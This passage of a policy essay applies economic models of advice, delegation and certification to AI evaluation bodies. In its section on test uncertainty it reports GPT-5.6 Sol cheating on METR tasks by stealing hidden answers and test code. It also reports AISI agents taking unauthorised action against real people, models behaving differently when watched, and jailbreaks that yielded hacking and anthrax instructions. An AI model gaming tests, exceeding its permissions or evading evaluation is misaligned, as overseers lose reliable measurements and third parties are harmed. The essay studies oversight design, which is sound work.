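A government could keep the decision and ask the expert for its findings. If it knew the expert always exaggerated by two weeks, it could subtract two. But an expert that expected this correction would exaggerate by four, the government would learn to subtract four, and so on.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models advice from an expert who can make any claim without penalty and whose claims nobody can check. If the expert is biased, they can credibly report only which of a few broad ranges contains the truth. The ranges become fewer as the bias grows, and beyond a certain bias the advice contains no information.

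Suppose a developer knows exactly how many weeks its model needs but wants two weeks fewer than the government does, and every value between about 0.8 and 11.2 weeks is equally likely, which again gives a *V* of 9. Crawford and Sobel's formula then allows at most two meaningful reports, "more than 10 weeks" and "10 weeks or fewer". The government responds with the middle of the reported range, which is 10.6 weeks for the first report and 5.4 for the second. When the model needs exactly 10 weeks, the developer would like 8, which is halfway between the two responses, so it gains nothing by lying about the range. If the government invited more detailed reports, the developer would understate the danger.

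In this example, the government learns more from a developer's warning than from its reassurance, which rules out very little. The government's expected loss is 6.25 if it hears the developer's advice and then decides, compared with 9 if it decides alone and 4 if it lets the developer decide. Wouter Dessein showed in 2002 that delegating often beats asking for advice when the bias is small relative to the uncertainty. But if the developer wanted four weeks fewer than the government, its advice would be worthless and the government would lose 16 by letting it decide. A government facing developers under that much pressure needs its own expert.

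Outsiders can partly check test results by rerunning a test or reading the record of what the AI model did. Crawford and Sobel's finding therefore applies better to judgements about what test results mean than to the results themselves. Current outside evaluators mostly advise on those judgements.

### Why anyone becomes an expert

So far we have assumed that the delegate already knows more, but someone has to acquire that knowledge. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished the right to decide from actual influence over decisions, which often belongs to whoever has the information. A superior who frequently overrules subordinates gives them less reason to gather information. A superior who hands over the right to decide gets more effort from them but loses some control.

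Sean Gailmard and John Patty applied a related argument to civil servants in *Slackers and Zealots* (2007). Becoming expert in a public programme takes effort, and the expertise may be worth little to other employers. Officials who care about policy will make the effort if they have some discretion and expect to keep their jobs long enough to use it, but other officials will not.

The weeks example shows how much say an expert might need. Suppose that studying a model takes the delegate 2 units of effort and cuts its uncertainty from 9 to 4. If the government always follows the delegate's verdict, studying is worth 5 units to a delegate that cares about the outcome. If the government follows it with probability *p*, studying is worth 5*p*, so the delegate will not study the model when *p* is below 0.4. If a government keeps the body purely advisory and often ignores it, the body may not study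 models enough to give useful advice.

This complicates the ally principle, because the people most willing to learn a subject tend to have strong views about it. A principal that wants a low *S* may have to accept some *b*.

The UK AI Security Institute is evidence for part of this argument, because it has attracted people who care about policy, as Gailmard and Patty would predict. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000), and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there. Some described the job as a government "tour of duty".

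The institute has no regulatory power, but its staff have the influence that Aghion and Tirole described. The Center for European Policy Analysis reports that the institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed all of them before release. A tester who sees a company fix a fault within weeks has some reason to look for the next one, even without the legal power to require a fix.

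### How much of the expertise is outside the developers

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (July 2026), two former US government AI officials and a colleague argued that few people can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way, and that these people increasingly work in the private sector. If the best testers all work for developers, a shared body will know less than the companies it evaluates and may have to trust their interpretation of its results.

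Britain has gone furthest towards building expertise in government. Its AI Security Institute had more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024. By mid-2026 it listed over 100 technical staff, a budget of £66 million a year and priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion. In October the government announced another £120 million for the institute (AFP, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*).

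Much of this expertise came from the developers. The institute's chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. In the model, hiring from developers lowers *S* and may raise *b*. The institute has taken some precautions, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, sold an early stake in Anthropic after joining.

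The AI Security Institute has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, by CEPA's count. The New York Times reported that it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, and its testers got OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips after about six hours. In April 2026 it was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Outsiders can therefore find faults that the developers' own teams missed or had not yet fixed. They can also lose control of a test. In 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

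The United States has much less. The Institute for Progress estimated that the work the government has assigned to CAISI would cost up to $84 million, which is close to what Britain spends and more than eight times the centre's $10 million budget. The estimate includes $24.6 million to develop evaluations and standards and $13.7 million to monitor AI and run evaluations. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had lost staff and that the head of its parent institute was also its acting director. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which suggests that at least one developer sees some value in a competent government tester, or prefers it to the alternatives.

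More funding alone would not solve the staffing problem under current hiring rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing that CAISI could use more resources, but that the specialists it needs could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* reports that AI companies frequently offer new PhDs total compensation twice the cap that applies to most government workers. An industry-funded body like the one Hassabis proposes could pay more.

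Outsiders' knowledge is also uneven. They are good at attacking a finished model but know much less about how it came to behave as it does. The New York Times reported that researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute receive no information about how companies train leading models, while the institute says it has "privileged access to their development approaches". Both accounts could be accurate if companies discuss their methods in general terms and withhold the details. But CEPA points out that national institutes have security information that developers lack. Someone who knows which obstacles have stopped actual weapons programmes can better judge whether a chatbot's answer would remove one.

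### What a test leaves uncertain

Even an expert body is useful only if its tests can give a clear answer. METR's (2026) evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June, shows how large *S* can be. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. It gave Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

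GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on these tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software setup. In one case it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended mostly on how METR scored such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
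|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. How to score a run in which the model steals the answer depends partly on what the evaluation is meant to find out. If the question is whether the model could carry out long research projects, counting the run as a failure makes sense, because the model has not shown that it can do the task. But the theft does demonstrate skill, which matters to someone worried about a model breaking out of its restrictions.

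More testing of the same kind would reduce only part of this uncertainty. The standard method's interval of 5 to 40 hours spans three doublings, which corresponds to a variance of about 0.6, measured in doublings. If an evaluator considered the three treatments equally plausible, the differences between their estimates would add a variance of about 3.5. Running the tasks thousands more times could bring the first variance close to zero but wouldn't reduce the second. Equal weights probably overstate the uncertainty, since METR has good reasons for its standard method, although treating "over 270" as exactly 270 understates it.

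METR nevertheless concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not reach the critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It relied heavily on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the publicly available long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own test had removed little of the uncertainty about the central question of capability.

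Britain's AI Security Institute has run into the same problem. In July 2026 it reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It also found that an AI agent's measured capability changes when testers let it use more computing power. Low-budget tests may therefore understate the danger, and the institute warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", as quoted in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A well-funded shared body could reduce this source of error, though a larger budget would help less with deciding what counts as cheating.

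A model that behaves better when it recognises a test is harder to evaluate. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in settings where they believe nobody is watching. METR took some comfort from GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour, reasoning that if OpenAI could detect cheating and concealment, it would probably also detect worse tendencies. METR would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. They might also be safer, but METR considers it impossible to tell the difference through a traditional pre-release evaluation, which lacks deep access to the developer's internal systems.

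Tony Rost argues more generally in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) that disclosure works when a company keeps a simple system secret, but stops working when the system can detect and game its evaluation. He compared six oversight arrangements, including the British institute, and rated all of them himself. He acknowledges that his sample cannot separate the effects of more capable AI from those of weaker institutions, so the pattern is a hypothesis.

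Testing is still useful. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current AI systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. Some findings also need little interpretation. If a tester gets a chatbot to produce instructions for making anthrax, as the British institute's staff did in front of a New York Times reporter, the safeguard has failed. A week of unsuccessful attempts is harder to interpret, because the safeguard may be sound or the tester may have missed a way around it.

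*S* is an average over both outcomes. If half of evaluations find a clear fault and leave a variance of 1, and the other half find nothing and leave a variance of 7, *S* is 4, as in the first row of the earlier table. A government that receives a clean result is left with the variance of 7, nearly as much uncertainty as it had at the start. Expertise is therefore a much stronger argument for a body that searches for faults than for one that certifies models as safe, as Hassabis's standards body eventually would.

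The British institute does not claim it can give such assurance. In a November 2026 letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, it wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems. It believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, but said it was "highly uncertain" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

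### What a body learns by seeing every model

Developers know their own models best, but they see little of each other's unreleased work. A body that tests every developer's models can learn things that no developer can learn alone, and this is the best reply to the objection that all the expertise is inside the companies.

Testing many models helps a shared body tell a fault in a test from a fault in a model. A developer that finds its model cheating may blame its own training methods, but an evaluator that finds cheating across many models has reason to suspect a broader cause, such as a weakness in the tests or in how the whole industry trains AI systems.

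Comparing two models can also be more accurate than measuring one. Suppose each model's test score contains an error with variance 4 that all models share, plus an independent error with variance 1. A single score then has an error variance of 5, but subtracting one model's score from another's cancels the shared error and leaves a variance of 2. The evaluator can say with some confidence whether a new model is more dangerous than those already on the market, even if it can't say how dangerous any of them is. This is enough to detect a sudden jump in danger, but it doesn't help if the models already on the market are too dangerous. The shared error also doesn't fully cancel when one model cheats far more than another.

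Some of the most useful findings from the UK's AI Security Institute are comparisons of this kind. The institute estimated that recent models anyone can download, such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. A government could use that figure to estimate how long it has to prepare before a capability becomes available to everyone. The institute's first Frontier AI Trends Report, based on two years of tests, found that safeguards were improving but every system tested remained vulnerable, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

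Developers can make some of these comparisons themselves, because they can test a rival's model once it is on sale. A shared body's advantage is limited to what rivals cannot buy, such as unreleased models, versions without safeguards and records of a model's reasoning. OpenAI gave METR all three for GPT-5.6 Sol. To compare models properly, a body would need the same access from every developer for every major release.

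One organisation does not have to do all the testing to get these benefits. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the British institute, told CEPA that he doubted any single evaluator could set global standards. A shared body could collect and compare specialists' results without employing every specialist, but it would need enough expertise to notice when one of them was wrong.

At the end of November 2026, in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham offered the British institute's expertise to other countries and to AI companies that want independent evaluation. The institute would still answer only to the British government, but other governments would face much the same choice as with a shared body. Governments without testers start with a large *V*, and would gain from British findings even if Britain's priorities differed somewhat from theirs. Countries with their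 own institutes, such as France and Japan, would gain less and have more reason to ask whose priorities determine what gets tested.

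## How delegation can make a safety promise binding

An evaluation body can be credible in two senses. People may believe its test results, or they may believe that a developer or government will act on those results as promised. A developer that hires honest testers can still break its promise by releasing a model that failed their tests. Whether the results are true depends a good deal on who pays the testers, but whether the promise is kept depends on the consequences of breaking it. Economists developed most of the theory of such promises while studying inflation.

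### The central banker who dislikes inflation too much

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that a government can choose the best available action at every moment and still end up worse off than if it had bound itself in advance. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for levees. Once people have built houses there, though, protecting them is better than letting them flood, so the government pays. People foresee this and build, even if the government meant what it said.

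Inflation has the same structure, because a government can raise employment for a while with unexpected inflation. Suppose the harm from inflation is half the square of the rate, and each point of unexpected inflation is worth 4 to the government. Raising inflation from 3% to 4% adds 3.5 in harm for a gain of 4, but raising it from 4% to 5% adds 4.5 for the same gain, so the government chooses 4% whatever people expect. People therefore expect 4%, and the country suffers a harm of 8 without any rise in employment. Zero inflation would be better, but people would not believe a government that promised it.

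Kenneth Rogoff's 1985 remedy was to appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. A banker who values a point of surprise inflation at only 1 would choose a rate of 1%, and the harm would fall from 8 to 0.5. With an expert adviser, a difference in aims only does harm, but here it gives the government a better result by the government's own standards. Rogoff also found that the banker should not care only about inflation, because such a banker would do nothing in a recession. The equivalent for AI is an evaluator somewhat more cautious than the government that appoints it, but not so cautious that it fails every model.

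The evidence that central bank independence lowers inflation has weakened over time. In 1993, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 industrial countries and found lower inflation where the central bank was more independent, without visibly slower growth or higher unemployment. Adam Posen replied that a strong financial sector opposed to inflation could explain both the bank's independence and the low inflation. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti had already found in 1992 that legal independence went with low inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones, where the turnover of central bank governors was a better predictor of inflation. In 2008, Daron Acemoglu and colleagues reported that central bank reforms worked best in countries with moderate constraints on politicians. Politicians under weak constraints could ignore the new law, while countries with strong constraints had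 less to fix. A law declaring an AI evaluator independent would probably follow the same pattern.

### Two reasons to delegate, two kinds of delegate

Central banks are the best-known case, but Western European governments have also handed utilities, telecommunications and competition policy to bodies that do not answer directly to voters, as Thatcher and Stone Sweet describe in *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions*. The political scientist Majone (2001) argued in *Two Logics of Delegation* that governments delegate for two reasons, which call for different delegates.

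For its promise to be believed, a government needs to delegate to a trustee whose aims differ from its own and whose powers it cannot easily take back. A government that delegates to save effort instead wants an agent that shares its aims, and the power to correct that agent when it strays. Such an agent would help the government break its promise if the government later changed its mind. Majone (2000) applied this reasoning to the European Commission, whose commitments he thought were becoming less credible as it became more political. He proposed delegating further, to independent European agencies.

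For an evaluation body, the two reasons lead to different choices on almost every point:

| Design choice | Delegating to save effort | Delegating to be believed |
|---|---|---|
| Aims of the body | The same as the principal's | Somewhat more cautious |
| Pass mark | The principal can change it at any time | Fixed before the test |
| Publication | The principal decides | The body publishes without asking |
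| Removal of leaders | Whenever the principal is dissatisfied | Only for misconduct, during a fixed term |
| Sign of a bad design | The body ignores instructions | The body never disappoints its principal |

CAISI is reasonably well designed as an agent of the US administration, which can replace its leaders and decide what it publishes, but that control makes it a poor trustee. Hassabis's body would have to be both agent and trustee, since he wants it to supply scarce technical skill and eventually issue a verdict that developers cannot escape. One way to combine the roles would be to have a testing staff that takes requests from governments and developers, and a small panel with fixed terms that rules on the results. The panel would still depend on the staff for its evidence.

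Legislators do not closely follow Majone's argument, which suggests that a trustee should have more freedom than an agent. Franchino (2002) examined 601 provisions of European Union legislation and found that legal constraints were, in general, more common where the purpose of delegating was credibility, perhaps because lawmakers are more nervous about a delegate whose aims differ from theirs. A government that sets up an AI evaluator as a trustee may well impose rules that turn it back into an agent.

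### What a published failure adds

Suppose a developer promises not to release any model that fails a safety test. If a model fails, the developer would gain 10 by releasing it anyway and lose 4 in reputation by breaking its promise. That is a net gain of 6, so nobody who knows these numbers believes the promise. Now suppose that a shared body runs the test and publishes the failure, and that the developer would lose a further 7 through the reactions of customers, insurers and regulators if it released the model. It would then lose 11 and gain only 10, so it keeps its promise.

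A developer might accept this arrangement because it benefits from being believed. If one model in five fails, the developer gives up an average of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 in profits it could have made by breaking its promise. If belief in its promise brings contracts and lighter supervision worth 3, joining leaves it 1.8 better off. A developer that expected more than half of its models to fail would stay out, so outsiders can infer that a developer that joins does not expect this. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) similarly argues that letting outside evaluators into a company is credible because the company gives up money, confidentiality and freedom of action.

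The margin of 1 is so small that the developer releases the model if it is worth 12 instead of 10. Publicity therefore restrains a developer least when the model is most valuable, which may also be when it is most dangerous.

The developer may also hope that the body misses the problem. Suppose the developer's own tests have shown the model to be dangerous, staff would talk (so the 4 is certain), and the body catches the danger with probability *q*. By breaking the promise, the developer then loses 4 + 7*q* on average, which exceeds 10 only if *q* is above 6/7, or about 86%. A body that misses 30% of dangers would not be good enough, because the expected loss would be 8.9.

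Finally, a body that only publishes its findings cannot supply the cost of 7 by itself. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, says that outside testers cannot change what companies do without other measures, such as a duty for companies to fix the problems testers find. If customers ignore a failed test, the cost of breaking the promise falls back to 4.

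### Rivals who would wait if the others did

Most of the 10 probably comes from customers who would otherwise go to a rival. Suppose a second developer also has a model that failed. If the second developer releases its model, the first still gains 10 by releasing too. If the second waits, nobody is taking customers in the meantime, and the first gains only 2 by releasing. Subtracting 4 for the broken promise leaves the first developer with a net gain of 6 from releasing if its rival releases, and a net loss of 2 if its rival waits. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each side would wait if it were sure that the other would.

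If the first developer thinks its rival will wait with probability *p*, its expected gain from releasing is 6 − 8*p*, so it waits only if *p* is above 75%. With five developers, where one release is enough to start the race, each must be more than 75% sure that all four others will wait. If the others decide independently, it must be a little over 93% sure of each one.

A shared body changes the calculation by raising the cost of a broken promise, even if the extra cost is well below 7:

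| Extra cost once the body publishes a failure | Gain from releasing if the rival releases | Gain from releasing if the rival waits | Confidence needed before waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no body) | 6 | −2 | 75% |
| 3 | 3 | −5 | 37.5% |
| 7 | −1 | −9 | None |

Two separate evaluators could impose the same extra cost of 3 on each developer, but neither developer would know how hard its rival's test was or whether the rival's evaluator was free to publish. With a shared body, each can see that the other faces the same test and publication rule. This raises *p*, while the extra cost lowers the *p* each developer needs. With an extra cost of 3, fairly modest trust is enough.

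Lawfare quotes a market-leading developer as expecting to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. While nobody can verify a pause, the company can say this without having to act on it, so the statement is weak evidence of what it would do. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. In one of the model's four cases, Trust, both sides would rather pause, but each fears that the other will take advantage. In another, Preemption, both race.

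Assurance helps only in the first of these. If a developer gained 6 by releasing while its rival waited, it would do better to release whatever the rival did, by 2 if the rival waited and by 6 if the rival released. Proof that the rival was waiting would therefore not stop it, and only a larger penalty would. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" describes a prize of that kind, and the newspaper points out that the larger the winner's advantage, the fewer agreements are rational for either side.

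A shared body also has a legal advantage over an agreement between rivals. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, US competition law could treat a pact among developers to slow down as an agreement to restrict output, and existing exemptions protect it only partly. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that such a pact would be a cartel that protects the largest companies. In the assurance game, developers need no pact because each reads the published results and makes its own decision. Some legal risk remains, since Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, counts joint safety testing among the kinds of cooperation that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter. The risk would presumably be greater for a body that also coordinated a slowdown, as Hassabis suggests his might.

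### How Anthropic's promise changed

In September 2023, Anthropic made a promise much like the one in the example. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026 without that commitment. In terms of the assurance game, Anthropic thought *p* was too low. It cited a collective action problem, in which "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" if it paused while others continued.

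An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A board member described the old approach as "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The comparison is fair. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he expected the sirens to change his mind, and the promise was meant to bind the company even if it later changed its mind.

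Anthropic may still have changed the policy because of what it had honestly learned. Anthropic (2026) also explained that its danger thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. These would be good reasons even for a company with no commercial temptation. The earlier policy had also worked when compliance was manageable: Anthropic introduced a stricter set of safeguards in May 2025, as promised. But Anthropic wrote the promise, interpreted the tests and decided whether to change the rules, so outsiders could not tell whether it had changed them because of what it had learned or because of commercial temptation. The board can amend the policy after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, provided that the company publishes the new text, and by July Anthropic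 had revised it four more times.

In its new policy, Anthropic promises delay in two situations, both involving models that could compress two years of past AI progress into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will hold its own back until it can make a strong safety case or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risk of catastrophe is contained, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

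The second promise is an assurance game in the form of a company policy. Applying it requires evidence about every competitor, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. One secretive developer is enough to release Anthropic from the promise. A shared body that examined all developers could supply the missing evidence. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to oversee all frontier developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate, with voluntary independent bodies as an interim measure.

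Less than seven months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for AI developers to improve their models more slowly. He proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access an employee has, so that the evaluators could report incidents and check whether the developer keeps its safety commitments. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree, with government help, on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek a global arrangement. Anthropic bound itself to the first step immediately and alone. Il Foglio noted that this step binds the company making the promise, while the other two bind its competitors.

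Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment on pace. They raise *q*, the chance that someone notices a broken promise, but they do not decide what happens next. They also work for one company at a time. OpenAI matched the pledge, and by November it had signed up four evaluators with different assignments, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR, for instance, would examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, while Transluce would look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. A competitor reading the results could not assume that it faced the same examination. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged that the developers were not giving evaluators the full access they had promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

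Developers sometimes hold back voluntarily. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that at the end of November, the leaders of both companies pointed to recent decisions to pause the testing and release of models that fell short of their standards. This is evidence that voluntary promises are worth something. But the pauses came within months of the Hugging Face attack, when a second accident would have been exceptionally damaging. They show that a developer can, for a while, have more to lose than to gain by breaking a promise, and each company could still decide when to end its pause. Amodei also seems not to want to rely on voluntary pauses. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he asked for legislation requiring testing, audits and embedded evaluators.

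### Governments with favourites

Governments also have a commitment problem. A government may promise to judge every model by the same criteria, then be tempted to break that promise when a national champion's model fails or a model from a company it dislikes passes. In the summer of 2026, Washington made two improvised interventions, the first affecting Anthropic and the second OpenAI. Fears about cyberattacks may have entirely justified both, as officials told Axios, but without published criteria neither company could check that the government would have treated another developer the same way. The removal of CAISI's new director, after officials worried about his ties to Anthropic, made it harder to trust that the government would be impartial.

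A body that answers to one government can relieve this suspicion only if the government actually gives up control of it. A body that answers to several governments has an additional protection, because a company that one of them wants to favour is a foreign competitor to the others' companies. The European Union has used this arrangement for decades to control subsidies. Its governments all benefit if none of them subsidises favoured companies, but each is tempted to, so they gave the European Commission the power to forbid such aid and require its repayment. In 2024, the EU's highest court upheld an order for Ireland to collect €13 billion from Apple, after the Irish government had argued for years that Apple did not owe it the money.

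The comparison is encouraging but imperfect. Two governments in an AI body might quietly agree to go easy on each other's developers, though publishing results in full would make this harder. A company can repay a subsidy that the Commission rules against, but nobody can recall a model that has spread across the internet. The Commission has also relaxed its rules when every government wanted to spend at once, as in the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic.

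### Taking the power back

The main objection to delegation is that whoever delegates a power can also revoke it. Bennett McCallum made this point about central banks in 1995. If a government is tempted to create inflation, it is also tempted to overrule or replace the banker who refuses, so appointing the banker only moves the problem.

Political scientists have also given reasons to doubt that a legislature would create a well-insulated evaluator, even if one would solve the commitment problem. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast showed in the late 1980s that US legislators write procedures to keep an agency faithful to the coalition that created it, rather than giving it the independence of a trustee. Terry Moe argued in 1989 that politicians protect their agencies from the next government because they expect to lose power, while their opponents use the same negotiations to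 add provisions that make the agencies ineffective. Kelemen, in *The Politics of Eurocratic Structure*, similarly concluded that the powers and management of EU agencies reflect struggles between EU institutions as well as administrative efficiency.

The usual reply is that revoking the delegation is public and harms whoever does it. In the developer's example, suppose that the developer can leave the shared body before the failure is published, and that it loses *r* by leaving. It will choose the smaller loss, *r* from leaving or 7 from publication, so its total loss from breaking the promise is 4 plus the smaller of *r* and 7. The promise holds only if *r* is above 6. A developer that leaves the week its test results are due will lose nearly as much as if it had failed, because everyone will guess why. One that leaves months earlier, complaining about the body's fees or methods, may lose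 very little.

The threat of revocation can weaken a body's independence even if nobody carries it out. Susanne Lohmann analysed the case of a central banker whom the government can overrule at some loss to itself. In ordinary times the banker acts independently, but under extreme pressure the banker gives way just enough that the government does not gain by overruling. Similarly, an evaluator that knows a developer would leave over a failed test may report "significant concerns" instead of a failure. A long record without open conflict therefore does not prove that a body is independent. The British Treasury has had an emergency power to instruct the Bank of England on interest rates since 1998, and did not use it in the first 25 years. That could mean that the Treasury had too much to lose by using it, or that the two never disagreed badly enough.

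A high *r* restrains only a decision-maker who bears it. In Turkey, revocation was public and costly, but President Erdoğan still dismissed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021. After the third dismissal, the lira fell by as much as 15% against the dollar, and inflation passed 80% the following year. People who had no say in the decision bore most of the costs.

Delegation to a shared body is harder to revoke if several parties have to agree to revoke it. Philip Keefer and David Stasavage found in 2003 that independent central banks held down inflation more effectively in countries where several political actors could block a change in the law. The members of a shared evaluation body could protect it in the same way, as long as they are not all tempted to abandon it at once. If a Chinese developer released a far more capable model, every American developer would want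 to drop its promise at the same time, and none would have much reason to object when the others left.

This is a particular problem for the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They first wanted federal supervision, Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, and they have kept FINRA as their model. But FINRA's power over brokers comes from the government. US law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to belong to FINRA, so a broker that leaves it has to leave the business. A developer that left the new authority could keep selling its models.

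## Who pays the evaluators and whether they should compete

A shared body loses fees when a developer leaves, and the people who write its reports know this. A private evaluator with a single client is under more pressure, because the client picked it, pays it and can hire someone else next time. When such an evaluator passes a model, outsiders can't tell whether the model is safe or the evaluator wanted more work. This doubt also hurts honest developers, because people trust their good results less than they should. Economists have studied the problem among credit-rating agencies, garages and pollution auditors, and disagree about whether competition between evaluators helps.

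### Why good firms want certificates

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), George Akerlof described a market in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Buyers offer a price based on average quality, which is too low for sellers of the best goods and gives them a reason to pay someone to vouch for what they sell.

Suppose five AI models would be worth 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 to a buyer who knew how safe each one was. A buyer who can't tell them apart pays the average, 6, for any of them. If a trusted certificate costs 1, the developers of the two best models each buy one and keep 9 and 7. Buyers now know that the other three are worth 4 on average, so the developer of the model worth 6 buys a certificate too and keeps 5. The last two models average 3, so the developer of the better one would gain nothing by buying a certificate, and the process stops. Sanford Grossman and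 Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that if proof costs nothing, every seller but the worst provides it.

This works only if buyers care about what the certificate measures. The law professor Gabriel Weil points out in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that much of the risk from frontier AI falls on people who neither build nor use it. A company might pay more for a model that won't delete its files, but it has less reason to pay more for one that refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen. If certification depended on customer demand, it would therefore mostly cover risks to the customers themselves.

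### What a single certifier would reveal

Even if buyers care, a certifier with no competitors may tell them very little, as Alessandro Lizzeri proved in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999). In his model, the certifier can learn a product's quality perfectly. It announces a fee and a rule for what it will disclose, and sellers then decide whether to pay.

Suppose product quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. If the certifier publishes the exact quality of everything it tests, its best fee is 2.5. Sellers with quality above 5 pay, the rest sell uncertified goods for 2.5 (their average quality), and the certifier earns 1.25 per seller in the market. But it could instead charge just under 5 and disclose only that a seller has paid. If buyers assume that any seller without a certificate has the worst product, every seller pays. The certificate then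 gives buyers no information about quality, so certified goods sell for the overall average of 5. Nearly all of that goes to the certifier, which earns almost four times as much as it would by publishing exact quality.

If some products are worth less than nothing to buyers, Lizzeri's certifier also reveals whether a product is one of them. This amounts to a pass mark, but it is set where buyers would set it, without regard to harm to anyone else.

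An industry-funded shared body would be in a similar position if it wanted to keep as many paying members as possible and could decide what to publish. It could then give nearly every member a pass. A non-profit body with cautious staff might not want to do this, and a rule requiring the body to publish full results would prevent it. The result therefore supports settling the publication rule before the body exists, and being suspicious of any body whose members never fail.

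Lizzeri also found that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything, because a rival can attract the best sellers by offering a more informative certificate. This is the theoretical case for having several evaluators, but it depends on buyers noticing which certificates are informative.

### Shopping for a pass

*Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009), by Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp, models a market in which every rating agency is honest, but the issuer of a security can collect several ratings and publish only the best one, and investors don't allow for this. Ratings of a simple security are so similar that collecting several isn't worthwhile, but agencies disagree more about a complex one, and the published rating is then too high even though no agency has exaggerated. More agencies make this worse, because the issuer has more ratings to choose from.

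The effect could be large for AI. Six independent tests that each miss a danger 30% of the time almost never all miss it, which is an argument for redundancy if any warning counts. But if the developer decides which result to publish, it needs only one test to miss:

| Evaluators the developer can try | Chance that a dangerous model gets at least one pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 3 | 66% |
| 6 | 88% |

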